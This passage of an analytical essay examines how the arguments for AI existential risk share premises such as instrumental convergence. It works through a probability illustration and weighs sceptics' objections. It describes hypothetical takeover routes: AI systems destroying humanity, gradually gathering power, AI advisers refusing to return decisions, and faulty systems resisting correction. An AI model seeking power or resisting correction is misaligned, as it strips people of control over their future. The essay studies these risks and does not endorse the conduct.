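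*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* praises a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on this kind of slow loss of control, which it treats as a major problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats. If so, disproving the takeover claim would leave this danger in place.

The argument from speed is harder to classify. By itself it doesn't require AI systems to seek power, since events might move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. But AI Impacts' overview groups it with the reasons to expect hostile AI agents to take control. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) supports it with a quotation from Carlsmith that is also about such agents. He worried that people would have too little time to learn from early accidents before highly capable planning systems arrived. Used this way, speed makes a takeover more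 likely to succeed, so counting it as a separate danger too would count it twice.

#### Human misuse, accidents and opinion

The arguments from human non-alignment and catastrophic tools don't depend on any theory of what AI systems want, because we know from history that some people want power and will use terrible weapons. Obedient AI makes both dangers worse, since a system that ignores its users is of little use to a dictator. Making AI systems more obedient could therefore raise the risk of misuse while lowering the risk of AI takeover.

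Most cases of human non-alignment aren't AI catastrophes in the sense used here. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, the result might be appalling, but humans would still control the future. The human non-alignment argument supports AI catastrophe only if the group caused human extinction or later lost control to its own AI systems. The catastrophic tools argument supports it more directly, because a weapon could kill everyone.

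The argument from powerful black boxes starts from the fact that developers don't understand how their AI systems work internally, so unexpected failures are more likely. AI Impacts objects that these failures may not do enough harm to threaten humanity. Instrumental convergence provides one answer, since a faulty system that resists correction can go on doing damage. Without instrumental convergence, the argument requires a single accident that kills everyone or can never be reversed.

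The argument from expert opinion partly repeats the other nine arguments, and AI Impacts left it out of an earlier draft. One commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* pointed out that the experts themselves didn't become worried because experts were worried. Someone who has studied the other nine arguments therefore learns from expert opinion mainly how other informed people weighed them.

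The table shows why the person who set up a vote on the ten arguments under that post doubted that it made sense to ask readers for each argument's likelihood ratio. Asked about each alone, a reader might give 3 for the competent agents argument and 3 for the second species argument. After counting the competent agents argument, the same reader might give the second species argument only 1.1, because it adds little besides a comparison with apes. The combined ratio would then be 3.3, but multiplying the separate answers would give 9.

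### A worked illustration

The general formula for shared premises applies to routes like these. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough to be a threat and, if it does, a 20% chance that instrumental convergence holds in its takeover form, meaning that some system with a real chance of overpowering humanity would try to. This form already includes the premise that the system's goals conflict with ours.

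Three routes need both premises, and each has a 50% chance if both are true:

- One system quickly destroys humanity.
- Many systems gradually gather the wealth and power that people now hold.
- AI advisers to whom people have handed over decisions refuse to give them back.

Two others need only capability, and each has a 5% chance if AI is capable enough:

- Somebody uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone.
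- Competition pushes people out of every important decision for good, although no AI system seeks power.

Suppose too that the routes are independent once we know whether the premises are true. If both premises are true, all three takeover routes fail with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the other two both fail with probability 0.95², or about 90%. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is then about 89%, and multiplying by the 80% chance of capability gives 71%. If instrumental convergence is false, only the other two routes remain, and the same calculation gives 8%. The total is 0.2 × 71% + 0.8 × 8%, or about 20%.

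Someone who ignored the shared premises would give each takeover route an overall chance of 8% (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5) and each of the others 4%. Treating the five as independent gives 28%, which is 8 percentage points too high. That error is modest compared with the difference between 8% and 71%.

| Change to the illustration | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Add a fourth takeover route with the same 50% chance | 21% |
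| Add any number of takeover routes | at most 22% |
| Add one more route that needs only capability, with a 5% chance | 23% |
| Make capability certain | 26% |
| Refute instrumental convergence | 8% |
| Establish instrumental convergence | 71% |

Adding another weak route that doesn't need instrumental convergence raises the total probability of catastrophe by more than adding any number of strong routes that do. Evidence about instrumental convergence itself can change the total even more. If an incident like the Hugging Face attack has the likelihood ratio of 1.6 for takeover suggested earlier, it would raise the probability of instrumental convergence from 20% to 29% and the total to 26%.

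The total depends mostly on the takeover claim. Defensible probabilities for that claim range from about 5% to 70%, which moves the total from 11% to 52%. Varying the probability for capability from 60% to 95% only moves the total from 15% to 24%.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog complained that the ten arguments don't separate the claim that a catastrophe is possible from the claim that it is likely. The commenter usually heard people dispute whether the risk was below 20% or above 50%. In the illustration, the total passes 50% only if the takeover claim is more than 67% likely. Misuse and competition are enough to show a risk worth reducing, but anyone who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome needs either the takeover claim or much higher probabilities for the other routes.

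Two of the simplifications matter. The first is treating the three takeover routes as separate, when they may be one danger described three ways. If they are, and that single route has a 50% chance, the total risk falls to 15%, and establishing instrumental convergence raises it to only 44%. The second is assuming that refuting instrumental convergence does not affect the remaining routes. If more obedient systems doubled the chances of misuse and of handing over control, from 5% to 10% each, the risk after refuting instrumental convergence would be 15% instead of 8%.

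### Do the counterarguments overlap too?

Sceptics' objections also share premises. Against the competent agents argument, AI Impacts objects that a lead in competence may not beat every other kind of power. Against the second species argument, it objects that elephants haven't dominated beetles, and against the argument from inferiority, that people don't lose power by owning superior software. Its longer page on competent agents adds that people will have AI tools too, and that some tasks leave little room for improvement. For example, no machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. These objections mostly depend on the claim that greater intelligence doesn't bring enough power to control people.

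Suppose a sceptic thinks this claim is 40% likely, and that three objections each have an independent 60% chance of preventing catastrophe if it is true and no chance if it is false. The chance that at least one of them works is 37%. Treating them as three independent 24% chances would give 56%, so the sceptic would be overconfident for the same reason as a believer who counts the takeover routes separately. Grossi (2025) similarly argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between the layers of protection in Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories make destruction more likely than it first seems, for someone with no reason to favour one probability over another.

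Other objections attack instrumental convergence itself. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace questions whether the goal-directed behaviour that companies will pay for is the kind that leads to a zealous drive for control, and gives horses as an example of useful creatures that pursue goals without much zeal. If AI systems turn out to be like horses in this respect, both arguments that clearly need the premise fail, and so does the version of the inferiority argument in which AI systems take over decisions by force.

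But this objection doesn't apply to every argument on the list. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* treats each sceptical position as enough by itself to refute the concern about AI, mostly by rejecting one part of the usual case and accepting the rest. That works against an argument that needs all its premises, but someone who relies on several separate arguments can give up the takeover claim and still worry about weapons, as the 8% in the illustration shows.

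The researcher who answered the ten arguments repeatedly used two replies. The first was that AI is like any other powerful technology, which the researcher said in some form in response to the arguments about human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, competition and large impacts. This reply is weaker in all four cases if AI differs from electricity in a way that matters, perhaps because it can act by itself or supply skilled labour to anyone who pays. The second reply was that systems able to control the future are a long way off. A commenter objected that the field had changed a good deal in the previous six years and completely in the previous twenty, so nobody should assume that today's methods will last. The researcher was writing in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack. The attack made it harder to answer several arguments at once by pointing to AI systems' limitations, though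 it didn't show that these systems could control the future.
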